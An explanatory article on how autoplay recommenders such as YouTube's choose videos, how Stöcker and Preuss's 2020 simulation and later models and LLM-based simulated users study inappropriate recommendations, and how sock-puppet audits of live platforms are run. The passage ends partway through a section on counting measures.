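# Testing autoplay recommendations with simulated users, and why inappropriate recommendations are hard to prevent

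## How autoplay chooses the next video, and what makes a video inappropriate

On a video platform, autoplay starts another recommended video when the current one ends, unless the viewer intervenes. A recommender system, software that selects and ranks videos for each viewer, chooses that video. Since about 2016, journalists and researchers have followed such recommendations from one video to the next, mostly on YouTube, and have sometimes arrived at conspiracy theories or at cartoons unfit for the children watching them. Stöcker and Preuss (2020), in *Riding the Wave of Misclassification*, used a small computer simulation to argue that autoplay is an especially troublesome part of the problem. They also argued that completely preventing inappropriate recommendations is very hard and perhaps infeasible, because a recommender has to adapt to what people watch.

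On 7 January 2019, BuzzFeed News reporters searched YouTube for "nancy pelosi speech" in a fresh browser session, with no account or viewing history. They played the first result, a BBC News clip, and then clicked the top recommendation each time. This led them to Washington Post footage of Donald Trump arguing with Pelosi, a CNN segment, a Trump press conference, four videos about the border wall with Mexico, and a video about a mysterious note that had supposedly frightened Jeb Bush. The tenth recommended video was tagged with the slogan of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal in American politics.

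BuzzFeed News followed 147 sequences of recommended videos from 50 search terms and played 2,221 videos. Many of the sequences led to harmless videos on other topics. For example, one search about the government shutdown led to a television series about Dubai's airport. The same search on the same day could also give a much duller result. The reporters clicked each video by hand instead of letting autoplay run, but they chose the one that autoplay would have started.

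### Autoplay, the up-next list and the short-video feed

YouTube tested autoplay on some accounts in December 2014. Tubefilter's *YouTube Tests Autoplay Feature For Next-Up Suggested Videos* (2014) described an "up next" box beside the video, with a switch already turned on. In 2015 YouTube enabled the feature for all desktop viewers, as Beck reported in *Autoplay Is Now The Default For YouTube Videos*. Beck thought the aim was to increase video views as Facebook gained ground. A later redesign moved the switch into the video player, where it disappears when the cursor is elsewhere. 9to5Google noted that YouTube had also stopped explicitly labelling which video comes next.

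According to YouTube's help page *Autoplay videos*, as it stood in July 2026, the player shows the next video when the current one ends, and the viewer can cancel it. Scrolling past the player or typing a comment also keeps the next video from starting. If the viewer does nothing, autoplay stops after 30 minutes on a mobile network and after four hours on Wi-Fi, which is enough time for 24 ten-minute videos that the viewer didn't choose. Autoplay is off by default for users aged 13 to 17 and in YouTube Kids, YouTube's app for children. YouTube said in 2024 that it was on by default for adults, but the current help page no longer gives a default for them.

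Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, point out that viewers who turn autoplay off still see a sidebar of suggested videos, the up-next list. Someone who clicks on a video in that list has looked at titles and thumbnails and passed over some of them. With autoplay on, the first video in the list plays unless the viewer intervenes, and the viewer may be asleep, in the next room, or too young to read a title.

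A short-video feed, such as TikTok's For You or YouTube Shorts, doesn't give the viewer a list of videos to pick from. Each video plays as soon as the viewer reaches it, so the viewer can reject it only by swiping on after it has begun. Automatic play is built into the format rather than optional. The feed is milder in one respect, because a short video typically repeats until the viewer swipes. An unattended phone therefore stays on one clip, whereas autoplay moves on to the next.

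Recommendations account for much of YouTube's viewing. A YouTube executive put their share at 70% of watch time in 2018, and YouTube's Devansh Tandon still described it as a large majority in a 2025 talk, *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube*. Yesilada and Lewandowsky cite a much lower figure of 30%, but this is a share of views, which counts a ten-second view the same as an hour-long one. None of these figures separates videos that autoplay started from videos that people clicked.

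### The recommender of 2016

The best-known public description of how YouTube picks these videos is now ten years old. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), written by three engineers at the company, described a two-stage system. One neural network cut a library of millions of videos down to several hundred candidates. Another network ranked the candidates, and the viewer saw the top few dozen.

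The candidate stage represented each video and viewer as an embedding, a list of numbers that act as coordinates, with similar items placed close together. YouTube's embeddings had 256 numbers each. To compute a viewer's embedding, the network averaged the embeddings of the last 50 videos the person had watched and, separately, those of their last 50 searches. It then combined the two averages with facts such as age, gender and location into a single list of numbers.

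The network learned these positions by predicting which video a person had watched next. It gave each video a probability proportional to exp(*u* · *v*), where *u* is the viewer's embedding, *v* is the video's, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The sum is large when the lists point the same way. After each wrong prediction, training adjusted the numbers slightly so that the video the person had watched would score higher the next time. After billions of corrections, videos with the same audience lay close together. This is a form of collaborative filtering, in which the system recommends to a viewer what people with similar viewing histories watched.

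When a viewer opened a page, the system selected the several hundred videos nearest to that viewer as candidates. It used a fast search that allowed small errors because an exact one would have taken too long. Nearness reflects who watched what, not whether a video suits a given person. If the same households play a children's cartoon and a cruel parody of it, the two videos will tend to be near each other.

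The ranking stage used more information about each candidate, such as the viewer's language and past interactions with similar videos. It also had a different target, which was expected watch time per impression (one showing of a video's thumbnail). Covington and his co-authors chose watch time over clicks because ranking by clicks favors clickbait, videos with deceptive titles that people open and soon abandon. In training, an impression that led to a click had a weight proportional to the time watched, and one without a click had a weight of one. The network's score for a video is therefore close to the total minutes watched divided by the number of impressions without a click.

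Suppose YouTube shows two thumbnails 100 times each. Twenty people click the first and watch for half a minute each. Dividing those 10 minutes by the 80 impressions that were ignored gives a score of about 0.13. Five people click the second and watch for eight minutes each, so its score is 40 minutes divided by 95 ignored impressions, or about 0.42. The second video ranks well above the first even though it got a quarter as many clicks.

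This reduces much of the clickbait, but it doesn't show why people keep watching. Stöcker and Preuss remark that a system built for watch time serves any motive that keeps people watching, "from joy to disgust". They also conclude from the engineers' description that the system was not designed to push viewers towards extremes. In their account, bad recommendations begin as classification errors, which viewers' behaviour then spreads.

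### What YouTube has published since

YouTube has since rebuilt much of this. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of finding candidates that YouTube now uses for both long videos and Shorts. It relies on a language model adapted from Google's Gemini. Each video gets a "Semantic ID", a short string of code words computed from its text, images and sound. In Tandon's example, two videos about volleyball may share the first part of the string. The model takes in roughly the last 100 videos a person watched, the video now playing and some facts about the person, then writes out the IDs of videos to recommend, much as a chatbot writes out words.

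Content therefore counts for more than it did in 2016. Shared audiences still matter because the IDs are trained to be similar for videos that people often watch together. When He and colleagues left out that part of the training in a test version, the model's ten best guesses included the video the person watched next 12.6% of the time, down from 14.4%. The new model also recommends a wider range of videos. To cover 95% of its impressions, it used 2.6 times as many different long videos and 13 times as many Shorts as the older model. This is good for niche interests, but it also means that more little-watched videos are recommended.

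*Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), written by Google engineers, is the newest account of the ranking stage. It describes a large model that predicts how likely a person is to click, like, dislike or save a video, and how long they will watch it. A second component, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), uses these predictions to decide what to show. On the page where a video is playing, that video is the main signal for what should follow, which is consistent with the BuzzFeed News session moving from one border-wall video to the next.

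Zhang and colleagues judge their changes by "valued watch time" and the number of "low quality impressions", so the company now measures more than how long people watch. Training the model for that page to make four extra predictions reduced low-quality impressions by 0.42% in an experiment. Such experiments typically put tens of millions of users in each group. The company hasn't disclosed how it defines either measure or the exact reward, so outsiders can't check whether a frightened child's viewing counts as valued.

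YouTube also keeps changing the system. In early October 2026 it altered its recommendations for Shorts to favour original videos over reposts, according to Satellifacts' *YouTube Shorts* (2026). A study therefore examines the recommender only as it was at the time. Yesilada and Lewandowsky also warn that researchers' models may not match the real mechanism at all.

### Contextually inappropriate content

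Stöcker and Preuss call a video in these sequences contextually inappropriate when it "violates the assumptions, intentions and goals" of the viewer, the uploader or both, within the current viewing session. This happens when a recommender shows a video to people it wasn't meant for, or to people it may shock, mislead or otherwise hurt. They chose this term over "harmful videos" because many of the videos are harmless.

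Contextual inappropriateness differs from illegality, which applies regardless of who is watching, and from breaking a platform's rules. Yesilada and Lewandowsky count a video as problematic if it violates YouTube's 2020 community guidelines, which cover areas including hate speech, extremism and misinformation. Those two categories depend on the video alone, while contextual inappropriateness also depends on the viewer and the session, so the same clip can be fine for one person at noon and inappropriate for another an hour later. The categories overlap, since Stöcker and Preuss grant that disinformation is generally inappropriate in any context. But YouTube told BuzzFeed News that none of the videos its reporters had asked about, including the QAnon videos, broke its policies.

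Stöcker and Preuss illustrate the definition with three cases.

Just before the 2016 American presidential election, Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, collected the recommendations that followed searches for "Trump" and "Clinton". More than 80% of the recommended videos favoured Trump, whichever name he started from, as The Markup recalled in *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022). Chaslot described a large proportion as divisive and as fake news. Videos praising a candidate are lawful, but these recommendations were inappropriate because people looking for Clinton mostly got videos against her. The lack of a comparison weakens the 80% finding. If most popular election videos that autumn favoured Trump, a recommender with no political leaning could have produced a similar result.

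In 2017, the writer James Bridle, and then several newspapers, reported that YouTube's recommendations led small children from real episodes of *Peppa Pig* and *Paw Patrol* to imitations in which the characters appeared in violent or lewd scenes, sometimes set to nursery rhymes. The imitations frightened some children, though an adult might take the same videos for crude jokes.

In 2019, three researchers studying political content in Brazil found a network of sexually suggestive channels. Recommendations from those channels led to ordinary videos of small children in swimwear or doing gymnastics, some of them uploaded by families. The recommendations brought some of these videos hundreds of thousands of views within days. The researchers published a working paper instead of waiting a year for peer review because the risk to the children was urgent.

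The home videos are the hardest case to solve with better predictions. A child who is shown a violent parody is badly served, and a parent may notice and complain. But the viewers of the home videos got what they wanted and kept watching, so the recommendations succeeded as measured by watch time. Only the families had reason to object, and all they saw was a rising view count. A moderator who looked at one of the videos on its own would have seen only a child doing gymnastics, and removing the videos would have punished people who had done nothing wrong.

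The definition is broad. Read literally, it includes the case of the person who wanted news of the shutdown and ended up on a video about Dubai airport, which at worst wasted their time. It also depends on what the viewer wants, which neither the platform nor a researcher can observe directly. Anyone counting inappropriate recommendations therefore has to use an observable substitute, such as a list of suspect channels or ratings by human judges, and the results depend on which substitute they choose.

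### Two ways of testing a recommender

Companies rarely let outsiders inspect their recommenders, so most of the evidence comes from audits. In an audit, outside researchers systematically feed the system chosen inputs, such as searches and viewing histories, and record what it recommends. The BuzzFeed News experiment was a simple audit done by hand.

Researchers simulate users in two ways. A platform model simulates both the recommender and its viewers on the researchers' own computers, as with Stöcker and Preuss. A simulated account is a scripted or staged account on the live platform. In *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025), for example, an automated browser played real Shorts and adjusted its viewing based on how relevant a language model rated each title. With a platform model, researchers can switch autoplay on and off for everyone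 and observe the effect, but they have to guess how the recommender works. Simulated accounts let them test the real recommender, though they can observe only its output.

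## A computer model of autoplay: how it was built and what it showed

*Riding the Wave of Misclassification*, published in July 2020, describes a model of a video platform that combines a much simplified version of the candidate stage of YouTube's 2016 recommender with simulated viewers whose choices feed back into the recommender. Stöcker and Preuss used the model to explore how viewers might spread the recommender's classification errors.

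### Videos as points in a cube

The model has 10,000 videos and 1,000 viewers. Each video is a list of 256 numbers between 0 and 1, the same length as YouTube's embeddings in 2016. The list is a point in a 256-dimensional cube, where distance works much as it does in a room. The distance between two videos is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers.

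Each video has a real position, where it would lie if the recommender had classified it perfectly, and an apparent position, where the recommender has put it. Stöcker and Preuss created the apparent positions by adding an error of about 10% to the real ones. Their wording is slightly garbled, but they seem to mean that each of the 256 numbers in a video's position has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one, so a typical video has about 26 wrong numbers. They didn't know YouTube's true error rate, but they thought the exact figure mattered little because a larger error would only make misclassifications spread faster.

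The recommender uses only the apparent positions. When a video ends, the recommender suggests the videos that appear nearest to that one. This is a reasonable simplification of YouTube's 2016 system, which searched from a position it had computed for the viewer. Google's *Retrieval*, a page of teaching material for developers, describes the same search from the video now playing as a way to find related videos on YouTube.

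### How the simulated viewers behave

Each viewer begins with a random video, which represents a search. When the video ends, there is some probability that autoplay starts the top suggestion, appropriate or not. If autoplay doesn't start anything, the viewer considers the suggestions, with one probability of accepting an appropriate video and another of accepting an inappropriate one. A viewer who accepts nothing goes to another random video. All three probabilities are the same for all 1,000 viewers.

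Once every viewer has built up a new history, the recommender retrains. It finds all pairs of videos that someone watched one after the other and pulls their apparent positions together with a weak force. This step represents collaborative filtering. The real positions don't change, because what a video contains doesn't depend on who watches it.

Stöcker and Preuss scaled the force so that all the pulls on one video, even if they pointed the same way, couldn't exceed the average distance between two random videos. In practice the pulls come from many directions and partly cancel out. Each test ran for 10 epochs, or rounds of watching and retraining. The published results are averages of 20 runs, which took about 70 minutes to compute.

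### When a suggestion counts as inappropriate

Stöcker and Preuss counted a suggestion as inappropriate if its real position was further from that of the previous video than the average distance between two random points. They used distance as a substitute for contextual inappropriateness because the model contains no violent cartoons or conspiracy theories.

They noted that the exact average is a difficult integral with no known formula for so many dimensions, and used a published upper bound instead. MathWorld's *Hypercube Line Picking* gives the bounds, which come from a 1976 paper by Anderssen and colleagues. In a cube with *n* dimensions, the average distance lies between

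√*n* / 3  and  √(*n*/6) · √((1 + 2√(1 − 3/(5*n*))) / 3).

For 256 dimensions, these bounds are 5.33 and about 6.529. The true average is only about 0.002 below the upper bound, so using the bound did no harm. A short calculation confirms that the upper bound is close. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so the sum of 256 such squares averages about 42.7, and the square root of that is 6.53.

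The spread around this average is more of a problem. The squared difference between two random numbers has a variance of 7/180, so the sum of 256 of them has a standard deviation of about 3.2. The distance is the square root of that sum, and its standard deviation is about 0.24. About 95% of random pairs are between 6.05 and 7.0 apart, so two random videos are almost never very close together or very far apart.

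The threshold falls in the middle of this narrow band, so it labels roughly half of all random pairs inappropriate. Increasing the distance between two videos from 6.5 to 6.6 is enough to change their label. Stöcker and Preuss acknowledge that distance is a more fragile notion in so many dimensions. They also say they simply assume that videos closer than the threshold are related, which may not be true.

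In the model, a recommender that chose videos at random would score about 50%, but on YouTube a random video would nearly always be unrelated to the last one. The model's rates therefore can't be used to estimate how many recommendations on YouTube are inappropriate.

The threshold would also miss some of the cases that prompted the work. A cruel parody of *Peppa Pig* has the same characters, colours and title words as the original. If the two differed at random in 26 of their 256 numbers, they would be only about 2.1 apart, and the model would count the parody as an appropriate suggestion. The threshold could also miss gradual drift, because the test compares each video only with the one before it. A recommendation chain could get from a Nancy Pelosi speech to a QAnon video in ten small steps that the model would each count as appropriate. The threshold does detect an abrupt jump to something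 unrelated.

### The five tests

Stöcker and Preuss ran the model with five combinations of the three probabilities.

| Test | Autoplay | Accepts appropriate | Accepts inappropriate | Change over 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations ignored | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rates of both kinds of suggestion stayed the same |
| Autoplay only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Appropriate suggestions fell slowly; inappropriate ones rose steadily, and so did views of them |
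| Only appropriate accepted | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Inappropriate suggestions rose, though nobody watched them |
| Only inappropriate accepted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Inappropriate suggestions rose faster; views of them rose slowly |
| Mixed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Accepted inappropriate videos reached 7 to 8% |

The test with no accepted recommendations was a check that the model worked. Viewers watched only random videos, so the pulls had random directions and the suggestions didn't get worse. The apparent positions did move slightly closer together, as expected, because most other videos lie towards the middle of the cube from any given video, so random pulls draw everything inwards a little. In the other tests the 20 runs also agreed closely, with standard deviations of about 1 to 2%, so chance didn't produce the trends. This agreement isn't evidence that the model's assumptions are right.

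The mixed test was meant to be realistic. Its viewers were fairly selective, and autoplay chose only one video in ten. Even so, the rate of accepted inappropriate videos was about twice as high as in the test without autoplay, where viewers accepted half of all inappropriate suggestions. This surprised Stöcker and Preuss, who concluded that autoplay has a dominant influence even when it chooses few of the videos.

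Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose the viewer gets one suggestion after each video. Without autoplay, an inappropriate suggestion has a 10% chance of being watched. With a 0.1 probability of autoplay, the chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. For an appropriate suggestion, the chance rises from 50% to 55%. Autoplay nearly doubles the chance that an inappropriate suggestion is watched, but raises the chance for an appropriate one by only a tenth, because it bypasses the viewer's judgement. This would happen even if the recommender learned nothing from viewers.

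But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of autoplay. Between the two tests, Stöcker and Preuss turned autoplay on, but they also raised the acceptance of appropriate videos from zero to 0.5 and lowered that of inappropriate ones from 0.5 to 0.1. In this model, accepting appropriate videos is enough to increase inappropriate suggestions, so it may account for some of the doubling. A run with the same selective viewers and autoplay at zero would have shown how much autoplay contributed, but the five tests don't include one.

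### Why accepting good suggestions led to bad ones

Inappropriate suggestions became more common even when viewers accepted only appropriate ones. Stöcker and Preuss explain that when viewers in their model follow any recommendations at all, the forces make inappropriate suggestions more likely.

An example with four videos on a straight line shows how this can happen. Suppose that videos more than 6 apart are unrelated, and that A lies at 0, B at 4, C at 8 and D at −5. B and D are therefore related to A, but C isn't.

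Some viewers now watch B after A, and others watch C after B, which are both appropriate choices. Each time the recommender retrains, it moves A and C one step towards B. B stays where it is because it's pulled equally in both directions. After two rounds, A appears to be at 2 and C at 6, so they seem only 4 apart. D, which nobody has watched, is now 7 away from A. The recommender will suggest C after A rather than D, even though A and C are really still 8 apart.

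Such changes happen easily in the 256-dimensional cube. If the videos are scattered evenly at random, the nearest of 10,000 is about 5.7 away from a given video, while an average one is about 6.5 away. A shift of less than 1 can therefore make an average video the nearest neighbour. The model limits the combined pull on one video to 6.5, several times the shift needed. This supports Stöcker and Preuss's suspicion that their forces were too strong. They said that the model could indicate a trend but no concrete values.

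The same geometry suggests that the original classification errors matter less than the paper's title implies. Before anyone has watched anything, the video that appears closest to a given one typically has a real distance of about 5.8, and the 10% error makes this vary by only about 0.15. The error would have to be almost five times its usual size to push the distance past the threshold of 6.53, so the top suggestion would hardly ever count as inappropriate at first. Inappropriate suggestions arise later, when the recommender treats two videos as similar because people watched them in succession.

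YouTube's current system has a safeguard against this that the model lacks. When He and colleagues train the Semantic IDs, they pull together videos that people watch in the same sequence and push apart videos that don't occur together. In the example above, no single viewer watched both A and C, so training would tend to separate them again. Training also adjusts how the system turns a video's content into an ID, instead of moving each video individually, so a few odd pairs should have little effect.

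The result for viewers who accept only appropriate videos could therefore come largely from using forces that only attract. The autoplay result is more robust because, if autoplay starts C straight after A, the two videos do occur together in somebody's history, and training pulls them together directly.

Even that route may be narrower at YouTube than in the model. In the final stage of training, He and colleagues teach their system to predict which videos people clicked, giving some clicks more weight than others. If videos started by autoplay don't count as clicked, the system wouldn't learn from those viewings to recommend them, but they could still appear in the viewing history it uses for later predictions.

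### What the model leaves out

In the model, autoplay means accepting suggestions without judging them. Setting autoplay to 0.5 has almost the same effect as giving every viewer a 50% chance of accepting any suggestion, good or bad. The test is therefore about indiscriminate viewing, which autoplay can cause but which also happens when someone habitually clicks on the top suggestion. The model can't show how much indiscriminate viewing autoplay causes on YouTube.

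Real viewers can also stop a video that autoplay has started. The model does not include watch time, so a video that someone closed after five seconds would pull on its neighbours as strongly as one watched to the end. Stöcker and Preuss fairly point out that people leave the room, or let YouTube run in a background tab, and don't know what is playing. The model describes these viewers accurately, because they accept whatever plays without judging it, and the recommender records a full-length view of a video nobody watched. The strength of the autoplay result therefore depends on how often this happens, and the values used in the tests, 0.5 and 0.1, are guesses.

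Stöcker and Preuss also left out the ranking stage, because it needs much more information about individual viewers. Ranking by expected watch time might push down an unrelated video that most people abandon, but it might also push up a shocking one that they keep watching. Leaving out this stage could therefore bias the results in either direction.

The model also has no moderation to remove videos or bar them from recommendations, so the errors can accumulate unchecked. Stöcker and Preuss would answer that moderation wouldn't catch videos that are harmless in themselves. That answer is good for a family's home videos but weaker for a violent cartoon parody, which a platform can at least keep away from children.

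A more basic problem is that the simulated viewers have no tastes. Stöcker and Preuss define contextual inappropriateness partly by what the viewer wants, but in the model it depends only on the distance between two videos. They call making the viewers identical a very strong simplification. Their program could give each viewer different probabilities, but they say they lacked the data for this. Because the viewers are identical, they also can't use the model to test their idea that small, very active groups of viewers have an outsized effect on everyone else's recommendations.

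With 10,000 videos, the model is tiny compared with YouTube. A larger library would usually contain closer matches for each video, but also many more unsuitable videos. Stöcker and Preuss chose this size because the number of distances to compute grows quickly as videos are added. They wanted to ask what-if questions and said that the model couldn't make good quantitative predictions, so the 7 to 8% figure applies only within the model. Within those limits, it shows that a recommender that treats successive views as a sign of similarity can get worse when viewers follow it blindly.

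### What happens when viewers have preferences

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) presents another small model of a platform, in which viewers do have tastes. It has 600 viewers, spread across the political spectrum, and 600 videos on five topics from Far Left to Far Right. The two extreme topics have 75 videos each and appeal strongly to only a few viewers. For each viewer, the recommender finds the 10 others with the most similar histories and suggests 20 videos that those 10 watched.

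In one simulation, viewers picked at random from the 20 suggestions. Wherever they started, they got more and more videos from both extremes. For those who began with a Far Right video, the share of Far Right suggestions rose from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps, modestly above such videos' 12.5% share of the library.

In the other simulation, viewers were more likely to pick videos that they valued. People who started in the centre then rarely received extreme suggestions. No group watched more extreme videos than it would have by choosing from the whole library without a recommender. Most people don't want niche content, and when they can skip it, the recommender learns to offer less of it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that the same would apply to non-political niche videos, such as those about Japanese carpentry.

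Both models thus link drift to indiscriminate viewing, but their results differ for selective viewers, whose choices still make the suggestions worse in Stöcker and Preuss's model. One reason is that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues trained their recommender entirely on selective viewers and then tested one newcomer at a time. A newcomer who chose at random could drift but couldn't worsen anyone else's recommendations. In Stöcker and Preuss's older model, what each person watches changes the recommendations for everyone.

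Horta Ribeiro and colleagues didn't vary their settings much either, and they compare their model to an existence proof. It shows that a simple recommender can lead an indiscriminate viewer towards the extremes without leading ordinary viewers there. Autoplay doesn't quite match either of their two simulations. It plays the top suggestion, rather than picking at random or offering 20 videos to choose from, and the viewer's only choice is whether to stop it.

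### Language models as viewers

Since then, researchers have begun to use language models as simulated viewers. They give the model a description of a person, a record of that person's past choices and a list of options, and ask it to pick one. The choice then depends on the person and the item rather than on a fixed probability of acceptance. The method is also cheap enough to use on a large scale. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) created 13,835 such agents to compare three ways of showing people more verified news, in preparation for experiments with real users.

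In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used language models in a feedback loop much like that of Stöcker and Preuss. The agents played shoppers, based on the histories of about 4,900 Amazon customers for office products and 19,400 for toys. In each of 15 cycles, a recommender showed every agent five products, the agent chose one, and the recommender retrained on all the choices.

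Yang and colleagues compared two recommenders that match embeddings, as YouTube's did in 2016, with two that write out a code for each product, as YouTube's does now. The variety of recommendations generally declined, and at first it fell faster with the embedding-based systems. They also measured how much two customers' recommendations overlapped, by dividing the number of products on both lists by the number on either. For office products, the average overlap by the last cycle was 0.22 and 0.14 for the embedding-based systems, and 0.11 and 0.06 for the newer ones. The results for toys were less clear, and one of the newer systems ended with the highest overlap of the four.

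This gives some reason to think that a recommender of the 2016 type is especially prone to feedback effects. But Stöcker and Preuss studied suggestions that stray towards unrelated videos, which is a different fault from narrowing. The agents also had to choose one of the five products every time, so none could leave, and there was no autoplay.

A model much closer to a video platform appeared in June 2026. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, simulated a whole short-video feed, including the creators who upload the videos. A digital twin is a simulation that copies the structure of a real system so that people can try out changes on it. Theirs has much of what the 2020 model lacks:

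- The recommender gathers about 100 candidates from accounts the viewer follows, from the most viral videos and from those nearest to the viewer's interests. It then ranks them by similarity, quality, how recent they are and social connections.
- New videos go to a small test audience and reach more people only if enough viewers respond.
- Viewers differ in traits such as attention span. They may skip a video within three seconds, and otherwise watch for a time that depends partly on how well it matches their interests.
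- After someone likes a video or watches more than 80% of it, their recorded interests move towards it. After a quick skip, they move away from it.

The last of these is especially relevant to autoplay. In the 2020 model, a video that autoplay starts always strengthens the link that led to it, whereas in the digital twin the viewer's reaction can weaken that link.

Language models play a smaller part in this system than its title suggests. Most simulated viewers follow numerical rules, since calling a language model for every choice would cost too much. Researchers can let a language model choose for some viewers, but the main experiments used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to plan creators' uploads and forecast trends. When the platform used the forecasts to promote topics early, average watch time per video rose from 9.66 to 9.79 seconds. Inequality in views also rose, from 0.89 to 0.96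 on a scale where 0 means that all videos get equal views and values near 1 mean that a few get nearly all of them. The main attraction of a platform model is that researchers can see such side effects before real people are exposed to them. None of the experiments covered harmful videos or autoplay.

The results depend heavily on how the simulated viewers are designed. In one of the smaller experiments, Zhang, Lin and colleagues replaced template-based viewer profiles with ones written by a language model and left the platform unchanged. Average watch time fell by about 16%, and the share of videos that viewers skipped rose from 36% to 43%. None of the policies they tested changed watch time nearly as much. They conclude that the profiles need to be checked against a real platform's records, which outside researchers seldom have.

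The digital twin also does a poor job of modeling whether a video suits a viewer. To simulate the decision to watch, it compares the viewer's 50 interest numbers with the first 50 numbers of the video's visual embedding, which are random numbers generated from the video's keywords and its creator's identity. Two cooking videos with slightly different keywords can therefore have unrelated embeddings, so the match is a poor measure of whether someone who likes cooking would enjoy either of them. Researchers would have to replace this part of the system before using it to study contextually inappropriate videos.

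Using language models more wouldn't automatically make the simulated viewers realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people using AI agents to complete tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, gave more positive feedback and showed too little frustration. The tasks didn't involve videos, but if simulated viewers have the same bias, they may keep watching unsuitable videos that a real person would turn off, and a test of autoplay would then exaggerate its effects.

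A second problem arises when researchers vary how active the simulated viewers are, as a test of autoplay would need to do. Some simulators give each agent an activity level that should affect only how long it browses, but *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that this setting also changes what the agent appears to like. Researchers who made some viewers more passive might change their tastes by accident and mistake the result for an effect of autoplay. *PersonaAct* (2026) adds that text-only simulators miss the images and sound that hold people's attention in short videos. A text-only viewer might well accept a *Peppa Pig* parody because of its title.

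These weaknesses matter most for viewers who are paying attention. Someone who has fallen asleep in front of YouTube has no preferences for a language model to imitate, and the crude 2020 rule that the viewer accepts whatever comes next describes that person well. To estimate how much harm autoplay does in such sessions, researchers would need to know how common these sessions are and what the real recommender plays in them.

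## How simulated accounts test a live platform

To find out what a real recommender plays, testers need a simulated account, which researchers call a sock puppet. It can be a registered profile or just a browser that keeps its cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a returning visitor.

### One audit from start to finish

In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok matches advertising to minors' interests. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, forbids this for the ads that TikTok sells. An audit of harmful videos follows the same steps.

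The researchers created four pairs of accounts. The two accounts in each pair had the same gender and interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics), but one had a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. TikTok's only information about their ages was the date of birth given at registration. All the accounts used TikTok's website in the Chrome browser and connected through proxy servers in Germany, which made their traffic seem to come from there.

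A new account has no history, so the audit began with a one-day training phase. The beauty accounts, for example, searched for makeup and skincare. The audit used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to check whether each result's title and description matched the account's interest. If they did, the account watched the video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Training stopped after 25 relevant videos or 51 candidates, whichever came first.

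Measurement took ten days in December 2025. Each account scrolled through its For You feed for an hour a day, at the same time as its partner, so the news and the time of day affected both alike. It watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched its interest and immediately skipped the rest. The program saved the description, hashtags and images of every video, including the skipped ones. If it had saved only the watched videos, the data would have reflected the account's choices as much as TikTok's.

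A second AI model then used three frames from each video to classify it as an ad labelled by TikTok, an ad disclosed by the creator, an undisclosed ad or something else. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand; one agreed with the model on 90% of them and the other on 88%. They dropped the two politics accounts because their feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which were hard for both the model and the humans to label. This left 7,095 videos from six accounts.

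Last, Solarova and colleagues compared the ads shown to accounts of the same age with different interests. A beauty account might see many beauty ads only because TikTok shows them to everyone, so they subtracted the share of beauty ads shown to the other accounts. For example, if beauty products make up 40% of the ads shown to the young beauty account and 25% of those shown to young accounts with other interests, the effect of the account's interest is 15 percentage points.

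With only one minor account and one adult account for each interest, the design can't separate the effect of age from chance differences between the two. Equal viewing hours also produced very different numbers of videos. The adult fitness account got 2,341 videos, averaging 14 seconds, while the minor fitness account got 876, averaging 36 seconds. One account can therefore get a smaller share of a certain kind of video than another account but still get more of those videos per hour.

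### An autoplay run

An audit of autoplay can be simpler, because the account doesn't have to choose anything. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, ran more than 12,000 autoplay sessions on YouTube's French news section before the 2022 presidential election. Each session began in a new browser inside a container, a sealed-off software environment that the researchers destroyed afterwards. A program picked a random video from the news page, played it for about five minutes, and then let autoplay play four more videos without clicking or scrolling. It also saved recommendations from the list beside the player, about 20 at a time. The sessions played about 59,000 videos and collected 1.31 million recommendations.

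The following pseudocode is based on that design, with an optional training phase and a rule for runs that stop early.

```
for each run from 1 to N:
    open a new isolated browser with no history
    set the language and location; save the date and settings
    if the test needs a viewing history:
        play the training videos
    open the seed video and make sure autoplay is on
    for step from 1 to K:
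        save the up-next list
        wait, without touching anything, for the next video
        if no video starts within the time limit:
            save the reason and end this run
        save the new video's ID, title, channel and start time
    close the browser and delete its data

label all saved videos, without knowing which run they came from
compare the results with control runs made at the same time
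```

The isolated browser keeps one run from influencing the next and keeps out traces of other browsing, which might also affect recommendations. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) tested this possibility by sending simulated users to news articles and then back to YouTube. YouTube's homepage showed no recommendations until a browser had played at least one video, so the researchers first played a sports video and saved the resulting recommendations as a baseline. A homepage test therefore can't start from an empty history, whereas an autoplay run can.

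Location matters as well. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of the languages that YouTube promotes in Kyrgyzstan, used computers in the country with browsers set to Kyrgyz. It used each simulated account only once and recorded autoplay separately from the homepage, search results and sidebar. A test of autoplay needs this separation because an unsuitable video that is fifteenth on the up-next list won't reach a viewer who is asleep.

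### Two ways to count

Suppose there are *N* runs, and researchers have labelled each video as problematic or not. The seed video is step 0 and doesn't count, since the researchers chose it. The two basic measures are:

share at step *k* = (runs whose *k*th video is problematic) / *N*

chance within *k* steps = (runs with at least one problematic video in steps 1 to *k*) / *N*
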